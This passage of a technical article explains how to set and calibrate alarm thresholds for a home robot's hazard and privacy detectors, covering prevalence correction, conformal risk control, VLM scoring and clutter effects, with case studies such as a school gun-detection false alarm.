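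A maximum miss rate makes sense when the harm is severe and permanent and a false alarm causes little trouble, for instance because the robot can check the object itself. It also gives a regulator a specific claim to test. But it does not limit false alarms. With a d′ of 1.52, a detector that missed only 1% of hazards would raise a false alarm in 158 of the robot's 200 daily inspections.

An alarm budget makes sense when people can't check every alarm. If one nurse covers 40 homes, a neutral threshold would send that nurse more than 500 false alarms a day, and most would go unread. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) builds such a limit into a cost-based threshold, so the threshold still depends on the costs. A budget is much harder to defend if its purpose is to spare the manufacturer complaints. In either case, the manufacturer should publish the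 resulting miss rate.

If the robot doubled its inspections to 400 a day but kept its budget of one false alarm a day, its threshold would have to rise, and the miss rate per inspection would rise from 34% to 42%. A hard cap on all alarms would be worse, because with a cap of one a day, the robot could raise no more alarms that day after finding the first lancet from a spilled box.

The cost rule is the best of these methods when people can agree on roughly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. It is harder to apply when misses and false alarms harm different people.

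### Who pays for each error

In a home, the carer loses time to false alarms, while a missed needle may injure the carer, the resident or a visiting child. The manufacturer suffers neither directly. If it sets the threshold alone, it will tend to raise it in response to complaints about false alarms, since most misses go unnoticed.

*Combining unequal variance signal detection theory with the health belief model* describes how to set the criterion for tinnitus treatment from the benefits and costs of each outcome, in a decision shared by doctor and patient. Sharing the choice of a home robot's alarm threshold in the same way would mean asking the resident and the aides for their cost estimates before installation, and again after they have lived with the alarms.

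False alarms also reduce the resident's privacy. If each alert includes a photograph, 13 false alarms a day send about 4,900 pictures of harmless belongings to somebody's phone each year, and even 2.3 a day send about 850. These pictures may show medicines, letters or underwear on a bedside table. Sending a short text first, keeping the picture on the robot until the carer asks for it, and deleting it after a false alarm would all reduce A. A lower value of A justifies a lower threshold, so protecting privacy better can also reduce the number of missed needles.

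Privacy-sensitive targets need a different calculation. If the robot recognises a medical record, it can blur that part of the image without telling anyone. A false alarm might blur a magazine, which does almost no harm, but if the robot misses a record, it may store somebody's diagnosis. The threshold for blurring should therefore be very low. The threshold for alerting a person to the record should be much higher, because the alert draws attention to it.

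### Give each action its own threshold

Besides raising an alarm or staying silent, a robot can slow down, look again from another angle, ask a person or stop. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* notes that the possible decisions need not match the classes, and the cost rule extends to this case. The engineer estimates the cost of each action with and without a hazard present, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

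The costs below are invented, with a needless question to the carer counting as 1.

| Action | Cost if there is no hazard | Cost if there is a hazard | Best once the probability of a hazard exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | – |
| Slow down | 0.01 | 80 | 0.05% |
| Look again | 0.05 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Ask the carer | 1 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Stop | 10 | 1 | 90% |

Each threshold comes from comparing an action with the one above it. Compared with looking again, asking the carer increases the loss by 0.95 if there is no hazard and reduces it by 38 if there is one. Asking is therefore better when the odds of a hazard exceed 0.95/38, or 1 to 40, which is a probability of 2.4%.

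With these values, the example robot would slow down or do more in about 20 harmless inspections a day, and in 13 of those it would take a second look or respond more strongly. Based on the first look, it would disturb the carer needlessly about once a day. It would stop unnecessarily about once every five years. A doubtful glint that doesn't justify a phone call can still justify spending a few seconds on a second look. That look gives the robot new evidence, whereas lowering the threshold would only change how it classifies the evidence it already has.

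The risk of stopping for a false alarm depends on what the robot is doing. Stopping does little harm while the robot dusts a shelf but may be dangerous while it helps someone out of a chair. A driverless car that stops on a freeway for a harmless shadow creates a hazard. The engineer should therefore set the alarm threshold separately for each task.

### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

A false alarm from a school security system can do serious harm, even with several stages of review. Omnilert sells software that searches security camera video for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to a later lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Maryland's education inspector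 general found that Allen's hand movements and the object's position and reflective surface together triggered the alert.

The system already had a graded response. Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and passed it on to the school district, whose safety staff could validate or cancel it. Only a validated alert was supposed to bring the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

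- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it.
- 7:17: The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first police officer arrives.

The principal had not seen the cancellation. The inspector general found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The district sent alerts to principals only for their information, but this principal acted on one and set off the most serious response.

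According to the students' complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched Allen and his three friends and found no weapon. The error harmed the boys, who had no say in the threshold or the procedures. The Banner reports that Allen went into therapy and avoided the benches where it happened. The alert had also gone to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department, which gives some idea of how widely a false alarm can spread a picture of someone who has done nothing wrong.

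Most of the system's false alarms do far less harm. Matthews reports that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the software's flags required a call. This rate isn't a PPV, because some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

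An engineer who estimated the loss from false alarms using a typical week would have counted only a few seconds of a reviewer's time for each one. Suppose an ordinary false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, but 1 in 5,000 leads to an armed police stop, which causes a loss of 50,000. The average loss per false alarm is then about 11 units, 10 of them from police stops, so β should be 11 times as high as the typical week suggests.

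Raising the threshold could get people hurt, because it makes the system more likely to miss a real gun. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The complaint alleges that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun, though no court has established that claim. By contrast, reliably telling everyone who saw an alert that it has been cancelled reduces the harm from false alarms without adding any misses. The Kenwood students want a court to bar the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

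## Correct the scores for real prevalence

The cost rule compares the probability of a hazard with a threshold, so it works only if the probability is accurate. Engineers often train detectors on equal numbers of hazardous and safe rooms, because a detector trained on few hazards leans towards "safe". The detector's probabilities then reflect a hazard rate of 50%, so they are far too high in a home where a hazard is present in 1 inspection in 1,000.

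### Multiply the odds

Of the two factors that make up the odds of a hazard, the likelihood ratio stays the same if hazardous rooms and safe rooms look the same in the home as they did in training. Only the prior odds change. Write q for the prevalence in training and p for the prevalence in the home. Dividing out the old prior odds and putting in the new ones gives

home odds = training odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

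A score of 0.99 from a detector trained with q = 0.5 corresponds to training odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying these by the ratio of prior odds, 1/999, gives home odds of 99/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of 9%. Equivalently, the correction subtracts ln 999, about 6.9, from the log odds of every inspection.

| Score after balanced training | Probability at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 | Probability at a prevalence of 1 in 100 |
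|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 99% |

The right-hand column could describe a bedroom where someone injects insulin. The same picture of the same glint deserves more concern there.

If an engineer considered a miss as bad as 100 false alarms and therefore set the threshold at 1%, the example detector would raise about 103 false alarms a day with uncorrected scores, instead of 2.3 with corrected ones.

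q has to reflect how the engineer trained the detector, so it may differ from the share of hazards in the image folder. If 5% of the images show a hazard and the training software draws hazardous and safe images equally often, q is 50%. If the software also weights each error on a hazardous image 19 times as heavily as an error on a safe one, the odds of a hazard rise by another factor of 19 and q becomes 95%.

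*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a released model that reads heart tracings. The model was run on 45,878 patients at a new hospital. Only 0.6% of them had excess fluid around the heart, but the model gave that condition an average probability of 38.8%. The model inflated the probabilities of all eleven specific conditions, both at the new hospital and on its own test data. The likely cause is that its output layer started every condition from roughly even odds, although some conditions were more than sixty times as common as others in the training data.

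Otabor and colleagues shifted the log odds using each condition's frequency in the training data, which required no labels from the new hospital. On the model's own test data, the average gap between predicted and actual frequency fell from 25.1 percentage points to 1.4. At the new hospital, the average predicted probability of fluid around the heart fell to about 2.2%, which was more than three times the actual frequency. The condition was rarer there than in the training data, so the correction assumed too high a prevalence.

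### Calibrate the detector

Prior correction assumes that the detector's probabilities were right for its training data, but they often aren't, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports that its image classifier was miscalibrated even without a prevalence shift, so changing the bias alone was not enough.

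Calibration methods adjust a detector's scores using labelled images that it didn't train on. If s is the log odds, two common methods are:

- **Temperature scaling** replaces s with s/t. The engineer fits one number, t, and a value above 1 makes the scores less extreme.
- **Platt scaling** replaces s with as + b. The slope, a, does the work of the temperature, and b moves all the scores up or down together.

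Temperature scaling can't correct for prevalence. A score of 50% has log odds of zero, so dividing by any temperature leaves it at 50%, but the correct probability for that inspection in the home is 0.1%. Correcting it requires adding a constant to the log odds, as the b term in Platt scaling does.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested this on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They calibrated neural networks on one mix of classes and applied them to test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. With temperature scaling, the probabilities became less accurate as the mix changed. A version of Platt scaling for any number of classes kept the error near zero, provided the researchers weighted the calibration images to match the expected mix. On the two-class tasks, this recalibration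 reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by 25% on average. Thresholds tuned on the original mix did not suit the new one.

These tests stopped at a ratio of 10 to 1, whereas the home robot faces 999 safe inspections for every hazardous one. The arithmetic is the same at any ratio, but small errors in the slope matter more at extreme scores, where the robot makes its decisions.

For the example robot, an engineer could fit Platt scaling to 300 staged hazards and 4,200 hazard-free inspections. Hazards make up 6.7% of that set, and weighting each hazard by 0.015 and each safe inspection by 1.07 brings the prevalence to 0.1%. The fitted probabilities then already account for the rarity of hazards, so correcting them again would count it twice. The same mistake can happen if the prompt tells a VLM how rare hazards are, because the model may already have lowered its scores in response.

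Platt scaling also assumes that the true log odds are a straight-line function of the detector's log odds. This holds if the scores for hazards and non-hazards follow bell curves of equal width. If the hazard curve is wider, as in the baggage data, the relation is curved. Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a rising step function, but it needs many more labelled hazards to estimate the steps at the highest scores.

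### Build the correction into training

Logit adjustment builds the correction into training. The software adds ln[q/(1 − q)] to the network's output before comparing it with the label. This term accounts for prevalence, so the network only has to learn the log of the likelihood ratio. In the home, the engineer adds ln[p/(1 − p)] instead. The method needs only the class frequencies, but the engineer has to retrain the network, and the output still needs a calibration check.

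Logit adjustment can change what the network learns, so unlike a correction applied afterwards, it could raise or lower d′. One team in RARE25, the competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, trained 25 networks this way. Jaspers and colleagues describe the team's entry as competitive, but the competition didn't compare the same networks with and without the adjustment. The team's own test results also varied widely because each test contained so few cancers.

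### Recalibration in RARE25

RARE25 tested detection at low prevalence, yet only two of its eleven teams explicitly recalibrated their scores after training. The winning team, IMSY, used a Platt-style correction. IMSY is a division of the German Cancer Research Center, where Godau and several colleagues work. Jaspers and colleagues trace IMSY's method to the group's 2025 article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*. They cite it for the view that prevalence matters most when engineers recalibrate a model, choose a decision rule and assess performance.

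The other team, MEDAI, fitted Platt scaling to a separate set of 100 images. Its probabilities therefore depended on the mix and appearance of those images, which the team acknowledged was a weakness. Most of the other teams tried to handle rarity during training, by showing the network more cancers or by weighting errors on them more heavily. This can leave the scores on an arbitrary scale. One team had to lower its threshold to 0.0078 to catch 90% of the cancers in its own tests.

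Recalibrating the final scores can't explain IMSY's win, because the main measure, positive predictive value at 90% recall, depends only on the order in which a system ranks the images, and recalibration doesn't change that order. MEDAI reported its best AUROC after adding Platt scaling, but AUROC also depends only on the order, so that gain must have had another cause. Recalibration would have helped if the organisers had asked each team to choose a threshold in advance.

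The neglect extends beyond one competition. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used the same public datasets as their own study, and only one mentioned recalibration.

### Estimate prevalence without labels

Prior correction needs a value for the prevalence, p. A human audit is slow, and prevalence can change when a resident starts a new treatment. Two methods estimate p from the robot's unlabelled inspections.

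The confusion-matrix method, also known as adjusted counting, corrects the share of inspections that end in an alarm. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-class version back to at least 1966. The alarm rate equals pH + (1 − p)F, and solving for p gives

p = (alarm rate − F) / (H − F)

For the example detector, this is (6.77% − 6.68%)/(93.32% − 6.68%), or 0.1%. The engineer needs labelled data to measure H and F, but the scores don't have to be calibrated.

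The prevalence estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the false-alarm rate in this home is really 7.0%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.47%, nearly five times too high, and if the rate is 6.5%, the result is negative. Measuring F on 4,200 ordinary inspections leaves an uncertainty of about 0.75 percentage points, which is more than enough to cause either error.

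Expectation-maximisation, or EM, uses the scores themselves. Marco Saerens and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in 2002. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for p, such as the training prevalence.
2. Correct every inspection's probability using that p.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the new p.
4. Repeat until p stops changing.

EM needs no labels from the home, but it does need calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that EM may not find the true prevalence unless the probabilities are right for every class. The paper proposes a method with a weaker requirement, which starts from the most confident answers and updates p one image at a time. This method beat EM on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects. But it counts each image under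 its most probable label, so it would probably undercount rare hazards. Even with the correct p, only 21% of the hazards in the example would have a probability above 50%.

In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) show that these estimates can work well but can also fail badly. They trained models to recognise crashes involving animals in 4.9 million records from four US states, then estimated how common such crashes were. Within a state, with true prevalences from 2% to 20%, the average error was 0.06 percentage points for EM and 0.08 for adjusted counting, compared with 1.27 for simply counting the model's positive answers.

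They then trained on three states and estimated the prevalence in the fourth. EM and adjusted counting came close for Colorado and Utah but estimated Iowa's 14% as 1% to 3% and Illinois's 5.3% as almost zero. The models still ranked the records well in all four states, with an AUROC of at least 0.964, and only the relationship between score and probability no longer held.

Even the best of these results would be inadequate for the home robot. An error of 0.06 percentage points is trivial when prevalence is 5%, but it is more than half of a prevalence of 0.1%. With perfectly calibrated scores, EM could estimate the example robot's 0.1% prevalence to within about 0.04 points after 100,000 inspections. Having people search 10,000 inspections would give a nearly as narrow interval without relying on the detector.

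A simpler approach uses the checks that carers already make. If they record whether each alarm was real, the engineer can estimate the number of hazards by dividing the number of real alarms by the hit rate. The example robot had 93 hits over 500 days, and dividing by its hit rate of 0.933 gives about 100 hazards. This calculation doesn't need the false-alarm rate, but it still depends on a hit rate measured with realistic targets.

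Each of these estimates should come with an interval. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes a method that calculates one by modelling the uncertainty in both the labelled and the unlabelled scores. Like the other methods, it assumes that each class keeps the same distribution of scores.

Rough estimates of the prevalence p and the costs are enough to set the alarm threshold. Doubling p moves the example's best threshold by only 0.23 standard deviations.

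### Set a limit on the miss rate

A family or regulator may care less about the probability of a hazard than about a promise that the robot will miss no more than 5% of hazards. Conformal risk control sets a threshold to meet such a limit without assuming that the scores follow particular distributions.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) uses the simplest form, which needs only images that contain a target. The threshold is the k-th lowest score among n such images, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the highest acceptable miss rate. The robot raises an alarm at any score at or above the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same population as the n test hazards, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more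 than α.

With 300 staged needles and a 5% limit, k is 15, so the threshold is the fifteenth-lowest score. With a 1% limit, k is 3. With a 0.1% limit, k is 0, so the robot has to raise an alarm at every inspection. A useful threshold at that limit requires at least 999 needles.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of test needles. With k = 3, there is a 42% chance that this robot's true miss rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the engineer has to use the lowest of the 300 scores instead, which is equivalent to the earlier rule that the robot must find all of about 300 needles.

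Since this method uses only targets, the limit on misses still holds if hazards become rarer and nothing else changes. The method does not limit false alarms. Sandireddy tested two public fire and smoke detectors on 4,306 images. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Conformal thresholds brought both detectors' miss rates within each chosen limit on average, but the false-alarm rate rose steeply as the limit fell.

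| Limit on the miss rate | False-alarm rate | Equivalent for 200 inspections a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1 to 3 |
| 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% | 2 to 6 |
| 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% | 13 to 44 |

The highest figures at the 1% limit came from a rule that ignored any detection covering less than 0.1% of the image. Some of the hardest images contained only a small distant fire, so the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them. A home robot that ignores tiny detections to avoid nuisance alarms would have the same trouble with lancets.

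The limit also applies to all targets together. At the 5% limit, one scoring rule caught more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. A robot could likewise meet its overall limit by catching nearly every spilled liquid while missing many needles. Each important type of hazard therefore needs its own threshold and test set.

When one image can contain several hazards, the engineer can use a more general formula. For each threshold, average the fraction of hazards missed per image over n labelled images, and call the result R. Then choose the highest threshold for which

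[n/(n + 1)]R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applied this formula to road scenes with a 20% limit on misses. The guarantee held only where the test images resembled the calibration images, and a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, which made the detector almost useless at night.

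Engineers can reduce false positives by building the conformal limit on misses into a network's training. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), this lowered the false-positive rate of networks that marked tumours in images by 23% to 42% on average, at the same limits on misses.

### Get a usable score from a VLM

All of these methods need a score that can vary, but many VLMs answer only "yes" or "no". If the software gives access to the model's token probabilities, the engineer can ask for a one-word answer and use

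s = ln P("yes") − ln P("no")

This score is a starting point for Platt scaling, not a calibrated probability, because it measures how likely the model is to write a word rather than how likely the table is to hold a needle. For longer answers, Cacioli averaged the log probability over all the words or word fragments so that length alone wouldn't lower the score.

Some commercial models don't return these probabilities. The engineer can then ask the same question 20 times at a fixed temperature and count the "yes" answers. This costs 20 times as much and gives only 21 possible scores. It also adds no new evidence about the table, because every answer comes from the same picture.

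Asking the model how confident it is takes only one call. Cacioli cites research from 2025 in which token probabilities separated a language model's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. That research used text questions, so engineers should check whether the result holds for household images. They can treat a phrase such as "very confident" as a category and measure how often the model uses it for hazardous rooms and for safe ones. If it appeared in 60% of hazardous rooms and 0.5% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio would be 120 and the corrected probability about 11%. Engineers should test a stated "95%" the same way rather than assume it means a 95% chance of a hazard.

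A "yes" without a score still has a likelihood ratio, H/F. For the example detector the ratio is 14, which gives a 1.4% probability that a hazard is present. But without scores, the engineer can't move the threshold. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, acting on every "yes" causes about twice as much total harm as using the best threshold. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, the robot should not raise an alarm on any "yes".

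### Recognise a failed correction in the logs

Prior correction, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are all monotonic, so they never change which of two scenes has the higher score and can't raise d′. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* makes the same point about AUROC. If the detector confuses lancets with pen caps, correction will lower the probabilities to match the actual frequencies in the logs, but the pen caps will still rank among the lancets. At any given number of false alarms, the robot will therefore find no more hazards than before.

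Good calibration on its own is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. A program that gave every inspection a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated in the example home but have a d′ of zero.

Correction also fails when the appearance of rooms or hazards changes along with the frequency of hazards. A new brand of lancet, a dirty lens or dim winter light changes the likelihood ratios, which the formula assumes are fixed. Unlabelled logs can reveal some of these changes, because the alarm rate barely depends on how common hazards are. If the example robot's alarm rate rose from 6.8% to 9%, hazards would have to be 27 times as common to explain the rise, so the engineer should inspect the camera and the rooms first.

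A lack of alarms can also indicate a fault. In Bello and colleagues' test on Illinois, the transferred model's scores were so low that the best threshold was 0.017. A rule based on prevalence set it at 0.41, so the model flagged almost nothing. A home robot with the same fault would make its home seem very safe. But at a threshold that normally produces 2.3 false alarms a day, three days without an alarm should happen by chance only about once in 1,000 such periods.

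A change that affects only the hazards is almost impossible to see in unlabelled logs, because 99.9% of the inspections contain none, but it lowers the hit rate on staged targets. Labelled data can also show a wrong slope. Otabor and colleagues measured a slope of 0.56 for one heart-valve condition. The correct slope is 1, and a lower one means that the model's scores are too extreme. Prior correction did not change the slope, but Platt scaling on data from local patients raised it to 0.99.

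Software can't safely choose between these explanations by itself. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that adjusts for changed image appearance by assuming that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. Prior correction adjusts for changed prevalence by assuming that appearance has stayed roughly the same. Either method will turn a real difference into an error if it is applied to the wrong kind of change, so the engineer needs some newly labelled inspections before using either.

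Calibration failures are hardest to see at the highest scores. In the example, only about 28 of every 100,000 inspections have a corrected probability above 50%, and 21 of those contain a hazard. A calibration set of 4,200 ordinary inspections would include about one inspection above 50%, so the fitted line in that range is extrapolated from lower scores, even though people are most likely to trust those alarms. On a calibration plot, the highest group holds a handful of cases, so its observed frequency jumps between 0% and 100% from month to month.

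Staged hazards show how often a real needle gets a very high score, but not how often a teaspoon does. To measure the second rate, the engineer should save every high-scoring inspection from ordinary use, have a person check each one, and pool the results from many homes that use the same camera and software. A hundred robots would make 100,000 inspections in five days.

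## Handle clutter and decide when to stop looking

Looking again can raise d′, which calibration can't do. A second photograph, taken from the far side of a table, may show a lancet that a mug hid in the first. How much a robot gains from another look, and how soon it can safely stop, depends largely on clutter. *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes* explains that the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues consider a scene cluttered when extra items, or their arrangement, make some task harder. In a home, the difficulty usually depends on how many other objects there are, how densely they lie and how much they resemble the target.

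### How clutter hides targets from people

Every extra object is one more thing to examine. In *Active visual search in naturalistic environments reflects individual differences* (Botch, Garcia and colleagues, 2023), 75 people wore virtual-reality headsets showing real indoor scenes and searched for a named object, such as a green bottle. They were slower and less accurate in cluttered scenes, with a correlation of about 0.6 between clutter and search time. Participants knew the object was always there, so they never had to decide when to give up.

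Clutter often slows people's searches before it makes them less accurate. In *Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter*, search slowed as clutter increased, most sharply when the layout was random, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. A robot that takes a fixed set of photographs can't compensate for clutter by looking for longer.

Nearby objects can also make something unrecognisable that people could identify out of the corner of the eye if it stood alone, an effect called crowding. People who suffer more from crowding search less efficiently, according to *Individual differences in crowding predict visual search performance*. Most laboratory studies can't separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the number of items, because they add items without enlarging the display. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* simulated one well-known set of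 displays and found that the average item had 0.1 crowding neighbours in displays of 3 items and 1.1 in displays of 18.

*On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* notes that targets are harder to find when they resemble the other items or when those items differ more from one another. A lancet is therefore harder to find among pens than among plates.

Extra objects would cause errors even for a searcher with unlimited attention, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a detector scores each object on a table separately, with a d′ of 3 however many objects there are, and raises an alarm if any score passes the threshold. At the neutral threshold of 1.5, a table with 20 harmless objects produces a false alarm 75% of the time, the same rate as for 20 independent video frames. Raising the threshold to 2.7 brings that back to 6.7%, the rate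 for a single object, but the detector then fails to flag 38% of hazards.

### Targets missed after the first find

A cluttered table can hold more than one hazard, and finding one makes people more likely to miss the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and psychologists call it subsequent search misses. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research on the effect and reports that it accounts for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

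The older name comes from the idea that people feel satisfied after finding one target and stop looking. Some do stop early, and people who search for less time after the first target miss more second ones. But early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists in one study spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. People also seem to become more likely to notice things like the one they have just found. They miss fewer second targets when both targets are identical, though they still miss some.

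The first target may also occupy attention or memory needed to find the second. In an experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, clutter around a target made people miss it more often when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one. In another, people missed fewer second targets when the experimenters removed the first from the display as soon as it was found.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers calculate it. People tend to find the easier target first, so the remaining one is often in a harder spot, and comparing it with all single targets exaggerates the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this bias in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. After the correction, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of their own data sets. In a third, from other researchers, it shrank from 1.63 standard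 deviations to 0.95 but remained.

An engineer can avoid this bias by photographing the same table with only a lancet, with only a medical record, and with both. If the robot finds the lancet less often when the record is also there, the second target is causing the extra misses, because nothing else has changed.

### Put a number on clutter

Counting objects works for letters on a screen but not for a kitchen, where it is unclear whether a bunch of keys is one object or six. Feature congestion, an established measure from Rosenholtz and colleagues, instead calculates how much colour, contrast and orientation vary from place to place in an image, at several scales. The reasoning is that the more these features already vary, the harder it is to add an item that stands out.

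*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) used feature congestion to test models that control robot arms. The team generated 6,000 scenes by adding 1 to 12 household objects to simulated tabletop tasks, such as placing a spoon on a towel. Success rates fell by 24 to 35 percentage points in the three models that attempted every task. Success generally declined as congestion rose, though irregularly at the highest levels. A common error was grasping a look-alike, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. The tests measured handling, not hazard detection, but a robot that makes this error could also pick up a lancet instead of a pen.

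Feature congestion has limits that matter in a home:

- It works on a flat image, so it can't register a syringe behind a cereal box. Rasouli and colleagues partly corrected for this by combining the robot's view with one from above.
- It takes no account of what the robot is looking for. A plain tray of white pens might have a low score yet hide a white lancet very well.
- It ignores the fact that people see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, as *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) points out about standard clutter measures in general.

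When engineers have labelled the objects in their images, they can use the labels to measure clutter instead. *SortWaste* (2026) combines the number, variety, sizes and overlap of objects on a waste-sorting line into one score. Detection worsened steadily as the score rose above 0.4, and most images scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Detection was also poor in some tidy images, probably because the objects were broken, dirty or bent.

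Whichever measure they choose, engineers should record how many look-alikes are near each staged target and report the miss rate separately for tidy and cluttered scenes. An overall score can hide the difference. In *Why Domain Matters* (2026), an underwater detector missed more objects in crowded scenes, but its summary score for those scenes was slightly better than for the mixed set.

### Private items among other objects

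ImmersedPrivacy, a test by Wang and colleagues, varies clutter directly. Each scene has one sensitive item on a surface that holds between 1 and 20 objects in all. The test uses ten kinds of sensitive item, with five layouts for each at every level of clutter. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models in May 2026, counting versions with and without a "thinking" step separately.

In one format, the model received a fixed set of views and listed everything it considered sensitive. Wang and colleagues report that recall and precision fell as objects were added, and that precision fell faster. Only the Gemini 3 models kept their precision above 50% once there was any real clutter. Five people who saw the same views stayed close to 100% on both measures, though they occasionally missed something among 15 or 20 objects.

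The models declined less steadily than that summary implies. Gemini 3 Flash, without thinking, found 58% of the items among 5 objects and 64% among 15, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 38% at both levels. Each level had 50 scenes, so the six-point difference is three scenes.

In the other format, the model could request closer views before answering. It was shown three photographs from about 60 cm away, then three from 50 cm and three from 30 cm. Under the prompt's rules, a wrong or incomplete answer counted as a failure, but requesting another view carried no penalty. Recall rose to about 0.8 for most models and hardly depended on clutter. GPT-4o mini went from finding almost nothing to being one of the best.

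Closer views did not stop false alarms. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Flash all listed more harmless objects as scenes became more cluttered. Every scene contained a target, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms in a room with nothing sensitive.

The recall figure is also optimistic for a real robot. The second set of photographs concentrated on the area around the sensitive item, and the third was centred on it, so the experimenters had already chosen where to look. A robot facing a full desk has to choose which of 20 objects to approach.

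Approaching an object helps partly because the object then fills more of the image. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested vision models on artificial scenes, using features averaged over the whole image. Accuracy was 20.9 percentage points lower with 40 or more distractors than with 10 to 19. Averaging mixes the target's features with those of everything else in the image, so enlarging the relevant area or cropping to it reduces how much unrelated content is mixed in.

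Models still miss some targets in close-up. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues showed four models the closest views and asked them first to list every object, then to say which were sensitive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking turned off, left the target off its list in 30% to 34% of scenes. Qwen3-Omni-Flash usually listed the target, but in 28% to 38% of scenes it listed the target without calling it sensitive. A sharper image might help Gemini, while Qwen needs a clearer definition of what is private. The targets included a shopping receipt and a favourite book, which some families wouldn't consider private.

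### The same task without pictures

Clutter reduces performance even when a model reads a description of the scene instead of looking at it. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) introduced EAPrivacy, a benchmark that gives the name and position of every object in structured text. Shen, Li and Li tested 16 models with one sensitive item among 3 to 30 distractors. On average, the models found the item 63.9% of the time among 3 distractors and 52.0% among 30. A second score penalises long lists by dividing each success by the number of objects the model listed. It averaged 45.8% with 3 distractors and 28.9% with 30.

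Part of the trouble was that 14 of the 16 models tended to interpret "sensitive" as dangerous or fragile, and listed knives and glass cups instead of private documents. So a robot's prompt should name the kinds of private items the robot has to find.

Wang and colleagues ran their own scenes in both forms, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model and number of objects | Recall from text | Recall from images |
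|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 5 objects | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 objects | 92% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash, 5 objects | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash, 15 objects | 74% | 0% |

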